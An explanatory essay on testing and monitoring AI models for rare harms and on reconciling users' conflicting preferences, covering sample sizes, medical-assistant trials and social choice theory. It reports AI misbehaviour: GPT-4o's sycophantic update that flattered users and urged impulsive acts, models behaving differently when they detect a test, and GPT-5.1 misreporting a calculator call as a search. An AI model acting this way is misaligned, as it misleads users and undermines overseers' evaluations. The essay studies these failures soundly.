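A limit on bad outcomes is of little use unless somebody checks whether the assistant stays within it. A company can test the assistant with users before release and monitor it afterwards. How much it learns from either depends largely on how rare the problem is.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a problem affects a share p of users, and a company recruits n of them at random. The chance that one participant escapes the problem is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them escape it is (1 − p)^n. That leaves:

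chance that at least one participant meets the problem = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Usability specialists often advise testing a design with five people. This advice is based on the assumption that a typical problem affects 31% of users, which gives an 84% chance that at least one of the five will encounter it. This works well for a ticket machine, because the team can fix the problems the first five passengers found, then test with five more.

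The 31% is an average, and averages can flatter the method. Imagine that half of a product's problems each affect 61% of users and the other half each affect 1%. The average is still 31%, but five people would find almost all of the common problems and only one in twenty of the rare ones, or about 52% overall. For rare problems the numbers get much worse:

| Share of users affected | Chance with 5 participants | Chance with 1,000 participants | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
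|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | almost 100% | 9 |
| 1% | 4.9% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.15% | 0.75% | 78% | 1,996 |
| 0.07% | 0.35% | 50% | 4,279 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

The last column uses the rule of three. For a 95% chance of meeting the problem, the chance of missing it, (1 − p)^n, has to fall to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n is roughly 3 ÷ p. If 1,000 people try an assistant and none of them meets a certain problem, the company can be 95% confident only that the problem affects fewer than about 3 users in 1,000. Among 800 million users, it could still affect up to about 2.4 million people.

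The formula assumes that every participant has the same chance of meeting the problem and that each person's result is independent of the others'. Real recruitment often violates these assumptions. If a company finds its testers through one university, the thousandth student adds much less information than the formula implies. Similarly, a thousand conversations with the same ten people are not a thousand independent trials. People in serious trouble may also be less likely to volunteer. If they sign up half as often as everyone else, the company needs about twice as many participants to reach one of them.

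A large panel can also include too few people from a small group. If a group makes up 1% of users, a random panel of 1,000 will contain about ten of its members. If all ten use the assistant without trouble, the true rate of problems in that group could still be as high as 26%, by the exact version of the calculation. To bring that limit down to 1%, the company would need to test about 300 members of the group, either by expanding the random panel to 30,000 people or by recruiting from the group directly. Direct recruitment is cheaper, but the company has to know in advance which group to look for.

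Even then, the formula gives only the chance that a participant encounters the problem, not the chance that the participant notices it or that anyone on the team recognises it.

### Users in crisis

These small shares are realistic for an assistant. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this means about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

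A week-long trial with 2,000 typical users would therefore have about a 95% chance of including somebody with suicidal plans. It would be much less likely to reveal a fault in the assistant's responses, because the assistant would also have to respond badly to that person. If the assistant mishandled one such case in ten, p would drop to 0.015% and the trial would need about 20,000 people for the same 95% chance of revealing the fault.

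OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are difficult to count because even a detector that is nearly always right raises many false alarms. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The true share may differ from OpenAI's estimate, but probably not by enough to make a panel of a few dozen people adequate.

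A company also has good reason not to recruit people in crisis to try an untested assistant. OpenAI relied instead on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o, depending on the kind of conversation. They agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

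This work found failures that an ordinary user trial would almost certainly have missed. But the clinicians judged only the assistant's answers, and none of the published figures measure whether people in distress understood them, followed the advice or were better off a month later.

### Testing the model and testing people with the model

Medicine provides the clearest evidence that a model can perform well alone while the people who use it do badly. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors first wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person should consider.

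The researchers then randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. A control group of 301 could use whatever they normally would at home, and most relied on a search engine or their own knowledge. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, naming possible conditions and choosing what to do, until every group had produced 600 answers.

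When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone were much less accurate when recommending what to do, at 56.3%. People using them chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

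Information was lost at two points in the conversations. First, participants often left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of what the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations with participants, compared with 95% when it received the full scenario, and the other two models showed similar drops. Second, many participants whose assistant had mentioned the right condition did not include it in their answer. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking those.

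The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They compared the models' scores on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams with participants' results on the matching scenarios. In several cases the model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenarios. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results on each scenario were unrelated to real people's results. They were also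 too consistent, choosing the right response either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

The last result matters for any company that hopes to save money by testing with simulated users. A simulated patient reads the whole scenario and reports it in an orderly way, whereas a real person may not know that a stiff neck is worth mentioning.

The trial's results may not hold for real patients or newer models. Participants were paid £2.25 to play a part, and someone with a real headache might describe it better, or worse if they were frightened. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. A newer assistant might ask about the stiff neck without prompting, which would make up for the first loss. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen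 the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs in use.

Later studies of newer models have mostly left ordinary people out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction on guiding people towards care, but no members of the public used them. It also describes an evaluation of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, the assistant recommended a check-up within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. When friends or relatives in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice in borderline cases shifted markedly, mostly towards less urgent care.

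*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated earlier work on under-triage, with models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition, the researchers removed the instructions and the forced choice between four letters, and sent messages written as a patient might write them. The format affected the measured failure rate, so some of what looks like a model's bad judgement may come from the test. But a realistic message from a researcher still isn't a conversation with a worried person, and neither study settles how the public would do with these models.

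Trials with people need not be slow. A later version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a randomised study from April 2026 in which 101 doctors each completed six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Because every doctor worked under all three conditions, the researchers could compare each doctor's results across conditions and needed fewer participants. Doctors know which symptoms to report, so the study can't replace one with the public, but a company could use the same design with patients before releasing a medical function. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before any deployment in healthcare. This goes further than ISO 9241-210, which lets a developer rely on inspection.

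### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on users before release, and the users liked it. The update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first public statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. The company later published a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

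The problem began in training, when OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another of the changes rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

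OpenAI then had three kinds of evidence about how the new version behaved:

- **Offline tests**, in which the model answers prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own Model Spec discouraged it and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- **A live comparison**, or A/B test, gave the new version to a small number of users. Their ratings, preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked it.
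- **Expert testers** inside the company spent time talking to the model. Some were worried about a change in tone and style, and some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

OpenAI had two sets of favourable numbers for the update, but a few testers had misgivings about it. The company overruled the testers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

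The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, but users had already received several days of bad advice.

OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge it in the live comparison. The model was bound to do well because it had already learned to win approval, and adding more participants would not have fixed this. An independent measure, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a week later, would have been more likely to expose the fault.

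Averages also conceal harm to a few people. Suppose 100,000 users take part in a comparison and 150 of them have suicidal plans. If the new version made all 150 switch from approval to disapproval, overall approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points. If everybody else found the assistant slightly more pleasant, that would hide the fall. In practice, some of the 150 might well approve of an assistant that agreed with them. And when the assistant encourages somebody's anger, the people who suffer, such as a partner or a colleague, don't get to rate the conversation.

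Companies should still consider what users like. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and users notice many faults that experts overlook. A company cannot stop every launch because a tester feels vaguely uneasy, since some tester probably always will, but these testers had given OpenAI a hypothesis it could have checked. A few hundred conversations in which people described a bad plan and asked for an opinion might have shown within days whether the model agreed too readily.

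ISO's definition of usability includes effectiveness as well as satisfaction, but OpenAI's live comparison mostly measured satisfaction, which helps to explain the mistake. User-based testing is also not always preferable to inspection, since in this case the inspectors came closer to the truth. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well and could compare the model's answers with what the company intended, while users could only judge whether they liked the answers.

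OpenAI changed its launch process afterwards. It committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the comparisons look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, and promised to give more weight to expert testers and to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. For some launches it also planned an "alpha" phase, in which interested users opt in to try a version and comment directly. This resembles the beta testing described in clause 7.5.4 of the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, where users know that the product is unfinished. However, volunteers for an alpha phase are likely to be enthusiasts, and may be less inclined than other users to complain about flattery.

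### Effects that take weeks

Even a perfect test of single conversations would miss some harms. An assistant that is good company on the first evening might become a substitute for friends after three months. The standard recommends long-term monitoring for this reason, but clause 7.5.6 adds that delayed effects "do not need to be addressed immediately" and can inform a later version. Waiting for the next version is reasonable if a ticket machine is awkward to use, but not if an assistant is making vulnerable people worse.

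OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked for such effects in a randomised trial of 981 people who used ChatGPT over four weeks, published in 2025. The researchers assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or free conversation. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

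The last finding may only mean that lonely people talked to the chatbot more, since the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but not the amount of use. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how participants would have fared without one. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15%, only one or two of 981 typical users would be expected to show heightened attachment in a given week. The trial could detect changes in the average participant but was unlikely to reveal much about the small group most at risk.

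The length of a single conversation also matters. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes work to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations, and to make the assistant respond properly when someone mentions suicide in one chat and later opens another. Testing a single alarming question reveals little about either situation. By October 2025 OpenAI had built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them.

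A company could follow a group of consenting users for six months and ask them at intervals about sleep, friendships and work. If it staggered the release at random, it could compare them with people who get the function later. This would separate the assistant's effects from existing differences between people who choose to use it and people who don't, which usage records alone cannot do. However, some people would have to wait for the function, and a company that changes its models every few months might replace the version being studied before the results arrived. The findings would still be useful if the effects came from constant companionship rather than from one model's manner.

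### Learning from real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how companies can use past conversations to test a new model before release for behaviour that shows up in the text of a conversation. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the replacements for undesired behaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur after release.

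OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in advance and compared them with what happened. Across several models, the typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15. The worst estimates were wrong by a factor of about ten. The method would also have caught one new fault before release, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

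Replaying conversations helps with models that behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify samples as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with almost 100% of samples from some traditional tests. If a model can't distinguish a replay from real use, it has no cue to behave better in the replay. OpenAI also searched the model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but that check will fail if future models reason less openly.

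Simulated deployment cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI estimates that one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new model mishandled one in fifty of those, the fault would occur once in 500,000 messages and simulated deployment would probably miss it. OpenAI therefore still uses deliberately difficult tests for rare and severe harms. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

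A replay also stops after one answer, so it can show whether the assistant gave the right advice but not whether the patient misunderstood it. Such misunderstandings were a large part of the problem in the Oxford trial. Past conversations can't show how people will use a function that doesn't exist yet.

Privacy limits what the company can look at. OpenAI removed identifying information automatically, used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models, and reported only totals. People who refuse may well have the most sensitive conversations, so the replay could underestimate the problems that matter most to them. The builder whom the assistant accused of fraud never agreed to appear in anyone's conversation, but if the company removes his name to protect him, it can no longer check whether the accusation is true.

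Outsiders have much less data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models. Although the conversations were old, the predicted rates for recent models were mostly within a factor of about three of the real rates. By the rule of three, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a fault that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

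A patients' charity with some technical help could use this approach to check a company's assurances about its assistant. It would work best for ordinary chat. Errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related faults, because WildChat contains little tool use and few long tasks. For agents, closely monitoring a small release may be the only realistic test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited use by employees had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from what it had found.

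### Reports from the public

Companies also need people to report problems, because conversation logs don't cover non-users or most of what happens after a chat. Clause 7.5.4 of the standard lists several kinds of report that a team can collect in the field, including reports of near misses and of effects on health. With a medical AI assistant, a near miss might be a patient noticing the wrong dose just before swallowing it. Near-miss reports are especially valuable because they arrive before anyone has been harmed.

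Open reporting can also find problems that are too rare for a trial to find in practice. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million. A trial would need about three million participants for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Among 1.2 billion users, 1,200 would be harmed, and if only one in a hundred reported it, the company would receive twelve reports. That is enough to start an investigation if someone notices that the reports describe the same fault.

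Jessica Dai, who studies public feedback on AI, wants to make more use of this kind of evidence. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) argues that ordinary people have important things to say about their experience of AI, but that decision makers seldom listen to them. Decision makers do pay attention to evaluations, so turning public feedback into evaluations could give people some influence over decisions that they would otherwise only hear about.

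Much of Dai's essay, which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in August 2026, is about who counts as the public. Dai has used posts on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit to study what users care about, but acknowledges that ChatGPT users are a very particular choice of public. Conversation records show how people use a system in its natural setting, but not why they asked or what came of the answer. Researchers can ask about those things in a structured study, but the setting is artificial, and adding more control generally makes it less realistic.

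Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, according to Dai, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. The workshop's participants did not know how this affects who takes part. The same uncertainty applies to the Oxford trial, which recruited through Prolific, the platform Dai describes as standard. Polls reach a wider population but, in Dai's view, support only coarse judgements. They can show that most Americans feel much less positive about AI than experts do, but not which fault a company should fix.

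Instead of recruiting people, Dai would let anyone who wants to report come forward. This suits affected non-users better than any of the other methods, because the builder and the illustrator can file a report without an account. It also has drawbacks that more reports won't remove. People who write in are likely to be more confident, angrier or better organised than those who don't, and a campaign can send a thousand identical complaints. Someone harmed by an answer they still believe has no reason to report it. The company also can't calculate a rate from reports alone, because it doesn't know how many people had the same experience and didn't report it.

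The company can sensibly use reports to decide where to look. If twenty people describe the same wrong dose, it can replay similar conversations to estimate how often the error occurs, then watch patients use the function to find out why they believe the answer. Someone must read the reports and act on them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out how OpenAI will track, investigate and disclose unexpected behaviour by its models, and came with six reports from the previous six months. The scheme is voluntary and covers behaviour that OpenAI itself has observed. A similar public record of outside complaints, with the company's response to each, would let people see whether reporting a problem had made any difference.

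## Conflicting needs in a large and varied population

A company can learn from trials and complaints what different people need, but some of those needs will conflict. The standard recommends resolving such conflicts and documenting the reasons. Clause 7.3.4 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text gives accuracy against speed as an example and also recommends recording the weight of each factor, but it gives no method for making the decision.

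In a single office, a design team can usually resolve conflicting needs. Suppose twenty clerks process insurance claims and disagree about a screen that makes them confirm each entry. The check adds ten seconds to each claim and prevents one error in every fifty claims. Each error takes twenty minutes to correct, so over fifty claims the check adds about eight minutes and saves twenty, and the team keeps it. The clerks share a task and an employer, the time lost and the time saved can both be measured in minutes, and the clerks who spend time on the check also avoid the corrections.

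The users of a general-purpose assistant may have none of this in common. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. These two wishes can't be measured in a common unit. A team could give secular comfort a weight of 0.6, write down its reasons and comply fully with the clause, but the users would still dispute the weight.

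### An average that hides a minority

Some conflicts arise even though everybody wants the same thing. Suppose 95% of an assistant's users belong to a majority and 93% of them succeed at a task, such as finding out when to take a medicine. The other 5% speak a language that the assistant handles badly, and only 40% of them succeed:

- majority: 0.95 × 0.93 = 88.35%
- minority: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%
- all users: 90.35%

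The assistant meets a 90% target, the level in the standard's example, although most of the minority fail. With 1.2 billion users, 36 million people in the minority would fail. The company could still meet the target if nobody in the minority succeeded, as long as 94.8% of the majority did.

The average also influences what the team improves next. A one-point gain in the majority's success rate raises the average as much as a nineteen-point gain in the minority's, so a team short of time has good reason to ignore the minority.

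The company could address this by applying the target to each group separately, but missing it for one group would then block release to everyone. If little written text exists in a group's language, the company may need years to reach 90%, and withholding the function from everyone else would not help that group. A lower minimum for each group would reduce the problem, as would releasing the function only in languages that meet the target.

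Separate targets also require many more participants. Estimating a success rate of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 people, so forty groups would need 5,600. Existing surveys are far too small for this. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) examined seven waves of Global Dialogues, a survey about AI with around 1,000 people per wave in 50 to 70 countries. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the world's population, the samples scored above 0.97 for gender but averaged 0.34 for country, gender and age combined.

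### A vote without a winner

Group targets don't help when people disagree about what counts as success. For example, three equally large groups might disagree about whether a company should release a powerful system to everyone, release it only to vetted organisations, or not release it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full release | Restricted release | No release |
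| B | Restricted release | No release | Full release |
| C | No release | Full release | Restricted release |

Group A wants the system's benefits to reach as many people as possible, while group B trusts only vetted organisations with it. Group C would prefer that nobody had the system, but objects most to privileged access. If banks and governments are going to have it, the group thinks everyone should.

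A and C prefer full release to restricted release, A and B prefer restricted release to no release, and B and C prefer no release to full release. Whichever option the company chooses, two thirds of the people would have preferred a particular alternative.

Holding the vote in two rounds produces a winner, but the winner depends on which options are compared first. If the company starts with full release against restricted release, full release wins and then loses to no release. If it starts with restricted release against no release, restricted release wins and then loses to full release. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order can get any result, with a two-to-one majority in each round.

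The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), if a finite number of people rank more than two options, no rule for deriving a collective ranking from theirs can satisfy all five of these conditions:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings, including rankings with ties.
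2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others prefer.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if everyone's ranking of two options stays the same, the collective ranking of those two also stays the same, however people's views of other options change.

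Majority voting between pairs breaks the second condition. The Borda count, which awards points according to an option's place in each ranking, breaks the fifth, because voters can change the order of two options by moving a third option in their rankings. In the example, the Borda count produces a tie, since each option comes first, second and third once.

Some theorists, following the political scientist William Riker, take Arrow's theorem to mean that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Others reply that nobody can reasonably demand all five of its conditions at once. The reply seems right for a company, which can give up one condition and explain its choice. The theorem doesn't imply that every vote ends in a cycle, and it doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting works. It also assumes that the voting rule uses only people's rankings of the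 options, not how strongly they feel. The theorem doesn't justify consulting nobody, because managers who decide alone take the role of the dictator, which one of the conditions rules out.

### The vote inside training

AI companies already combine conflicting preferences when they train their models. In post-training, people often choose the better of two answers, and a second model learns from these choices to score other answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the formula that turns the choices into scores a "hidden ballot box".

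Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, the standard method ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's rank depends on how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose that 55% of people rank a religious answer to the grieving user first, a neutral one second and a secular one third. The other 45% rank the neutral answer first, the secular one second and the religious one third. The scores are:

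- religious: (55% + 55%) ÷ 2 = 55%
- neutral: (45% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 72.5%
- secular: (45% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 22.5%

Training would favour the neutral answer, although a majority prefers the religious one to it. Many people would consider that a fair compromise. Critics of the rule object that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. A developer that trains this way has chosen a weighting, perhaps without noticing, and clause 7.3.4 recommends documenting weightings of this kind.

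### How far people disagree

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 the participants rated the importance of various qualities in an AI model from 0 to 100, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Most agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89. Opinions on whether a model should be aligned with values varied widely, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

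The models in that study are long out of date, but this matters little for the importance ratings because participants gave them before talking to any model. The sample is a bigger limitation. All the participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the study could easily have understated how much people around the world disagree.

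*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern in the values people asked for. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value exceeded 23%. People disagreed about whether an AI model should behave like a human.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 15,000 people, ten times as many as PRISM, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant read 20 everyday requests and chose between four answers to each. The answers differed, for example, in whether they reflected traditional or secular values and whether they put security or self-expression first. Most people were near the middle overall, but every country had substantial numbers with each combination of values. The researchers had selected answers to bring out these differences, so people would probably disagree less in ordinary use.

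The 21 models the researchers tested showed much less variety. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. This also distorts the data that companies collect, because users cannot choose a kind of answer they are not offered. When the researchers had models write four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. Asking a model to write all four at once, with diverse values, raised the figure to 60%, which is an easy improvement for any company that tests answers with users.

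These studies concern how an assistant should answer, whereas the World Values Survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (2026) analysed provisional data from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, of whom 19,389 answered favourably and 14,414 unfavourably. Another 4,730 had not heard of AI. The sample does not represent the world, and a person who thinks AI is bad for humanity might still oppose a ban on a particular product. Even so, opinion split 57 to 43 among those who gave either answer, so a company should not expect any release policy to please nearly everyone.

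### Different answers for different people and places

The company doesn't have to choose between the religious and the secular answer if it can give each user the one they want. No single user supplies enough data to train a separate model, so the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey treat each person as a mixture of a few common sets of preferences, estimated from a handful of choices.

PRISM suggests a limit to personalisation. People disagree about values but nearly all want accuracy, so an assistant can adapt its tone, length and religious language but should give everyone the same dose for the same medicine. The limits also have to protect other people. For example, a user who enjoys gossip should not be able to choose an assistant that falsely says the builder has criminal convictions.

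The main objection is that an assistant that adapts to its users may narrow what they read and reinforce what they already believe. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o makes this plausible. But people do not always prefer the more agreeable answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected. In the English-language part, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, with no difference in the rest. However, these people were comparing answers for a study, and someone in the middle of a quarrel may well choose the answer that takes their side.

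Personalisation cannot settle whether to release a system that attackers could use, because one user's settings don't protect a hospital from another user's attack. A company could instead release different versions in different places, or withhold the system from some places entirely. This is sensible for matters such as legal advice, where the right answer depends on the country, and a government may require it.

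Letting each country decide for itself works less well as a response to disagreement about values. Zhang and colleagues found wide disagreement within all five countries they studied, so majority decisions would leave a dissatisfied minority in each one. National decisions also offer little protection when the effects cross borders. A country that refuses a system can still be attacked by someone using it in another country.

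### Rights, stakes and discussion

A company could also rule out some options before anyone votes, such as those that would violate the builder's right not to be called a fraud. But people who disagree about values also disagree about rights. The builder's right to his reputation can conflict with a journalist's right to report a real conviction, and somebody has to decide the limits of each.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that letting people control their own affairs can conflict with a preference they all share. Suppose a company offers a family one trial place with a companion chatbot. Ann would most like the place to stay empty, but would rather take it herself than see her brother Ben become attached to a chatbot. Ben would most like Ann to take it, but would rather take it himself than waste it. If each decides only for themselves, Ann declines and Ben accepts, although both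 would have preferred Ann to take the place. Most people would probably accept such a result in exchange for control over their own lives.

Weighting votes by stake could help the illustrators against a large and mildly interested majority, but it does little for the three groups. The cycle continues as long as each group has less weight than the other two combined. If C's votes counted one and a half times, for example, restricted release would still beat no release by 2 to 1.5. A group with more weight than the other two combined would get its first choice, so the groups would then argue about the weights instead of the release.

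Measuring how much each person has at stake is also difficult. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. PRISM's participants rated answers on a sliding scale, which records how strongly they felt, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings. The usual training data contain even less information about strength of feeling. Halpern and colleagues explain that a single comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one divided between two passionate halves, because both split 50 to 50. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, so companies could learn more with little extra work.

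Discussion before the vote might remove the cycle. Suppose C talks to B and decides that restricted release is less dangerous than full release. C now ranks no release first, restricted release second and full release third, and restricted release beats both alternatives by two to one. All three groups' preferences are now single-peaked, meaning that the options lie along a line, here from no release to full release, and each group likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when an odd number of voters have such preferences. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the original rankings were not single-peaked in any order of the options.

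The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to this pattern. But C's original view is coherent, and an organiser who made eliminating it the aim of the discussion would be pressuring C rather than listening.

Discussion with a chatbot adds a risk of influence. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), American participants talked with language models about politics or AI policy for an average of ten minutes. On AI policy, 43.8% said the conversation had changed their views. Across all 4,088 participants, opinions shifted in much the same way as in deliberative polls, where people discuss a subject with one another. Using chatbots would make discussion affordable for very large groups, but it would also let a company influence the voters if its own model led the discussion about releasing its next one.

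### Choosing statements that represent a population

A company can also try to describe the main positions fairly before it looks for a winner. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, developed a method for choosing a few statements that represent a population in proportion. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method works like this:

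1. Participants describe their views in their own words and rate some example statements.
2. The program groups people with similar views, and a language model drafts a statement that each group might accept.
3. The model predicts how every participant would rate each draft, from 0 to 6. The program chooses the draft with the best 20th-highest rating, so that at least 20 people should like it.
4. The program sets aside the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, because they now have a statement.
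5. It repeats the steps from the second onwards with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20, until it has five statements.

If the model drafts and predicts perfectly, the result satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. This means the people can be divided equally among the statements without ignoring any group of 20 or more. A group is ignored if all its members would rate the same alternative statement at or above a certain level, but each rates their assigned statement below that level.

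Real models fall short of this. In a test on held-out statements, the predictions were wrong by an average of 0.93 points. Nevertheless, a pilot on abortion policy in August 2024 went well. The researchers drew up five statements from 100 Americans' answers, showed them to another 100, and assigned each person one statement to maximise the ratings. Of the second group, 84 people said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This was only a modest advantage over asking GPT-4o for five representative statements, for which the figure was 78.

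It matters that each statement represents the same number of people, because a summary that gives every opinion equal space can mislead. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up to the earlier paper, gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would make the group look evenly divided. The paper's method limits the total number of words and, in this example, gives nine tenths of them to the majority's opinion. It did better than four simpler methods on four datasets, but a language model rated the results, not the people whose opinions they summarised.

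An AI company that used its own model to summarise criticism of itself would need a stronger check. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on one another's statements as well as the model's, and accepting the model's set of statements only if the vote reveals no group whose views were left out.

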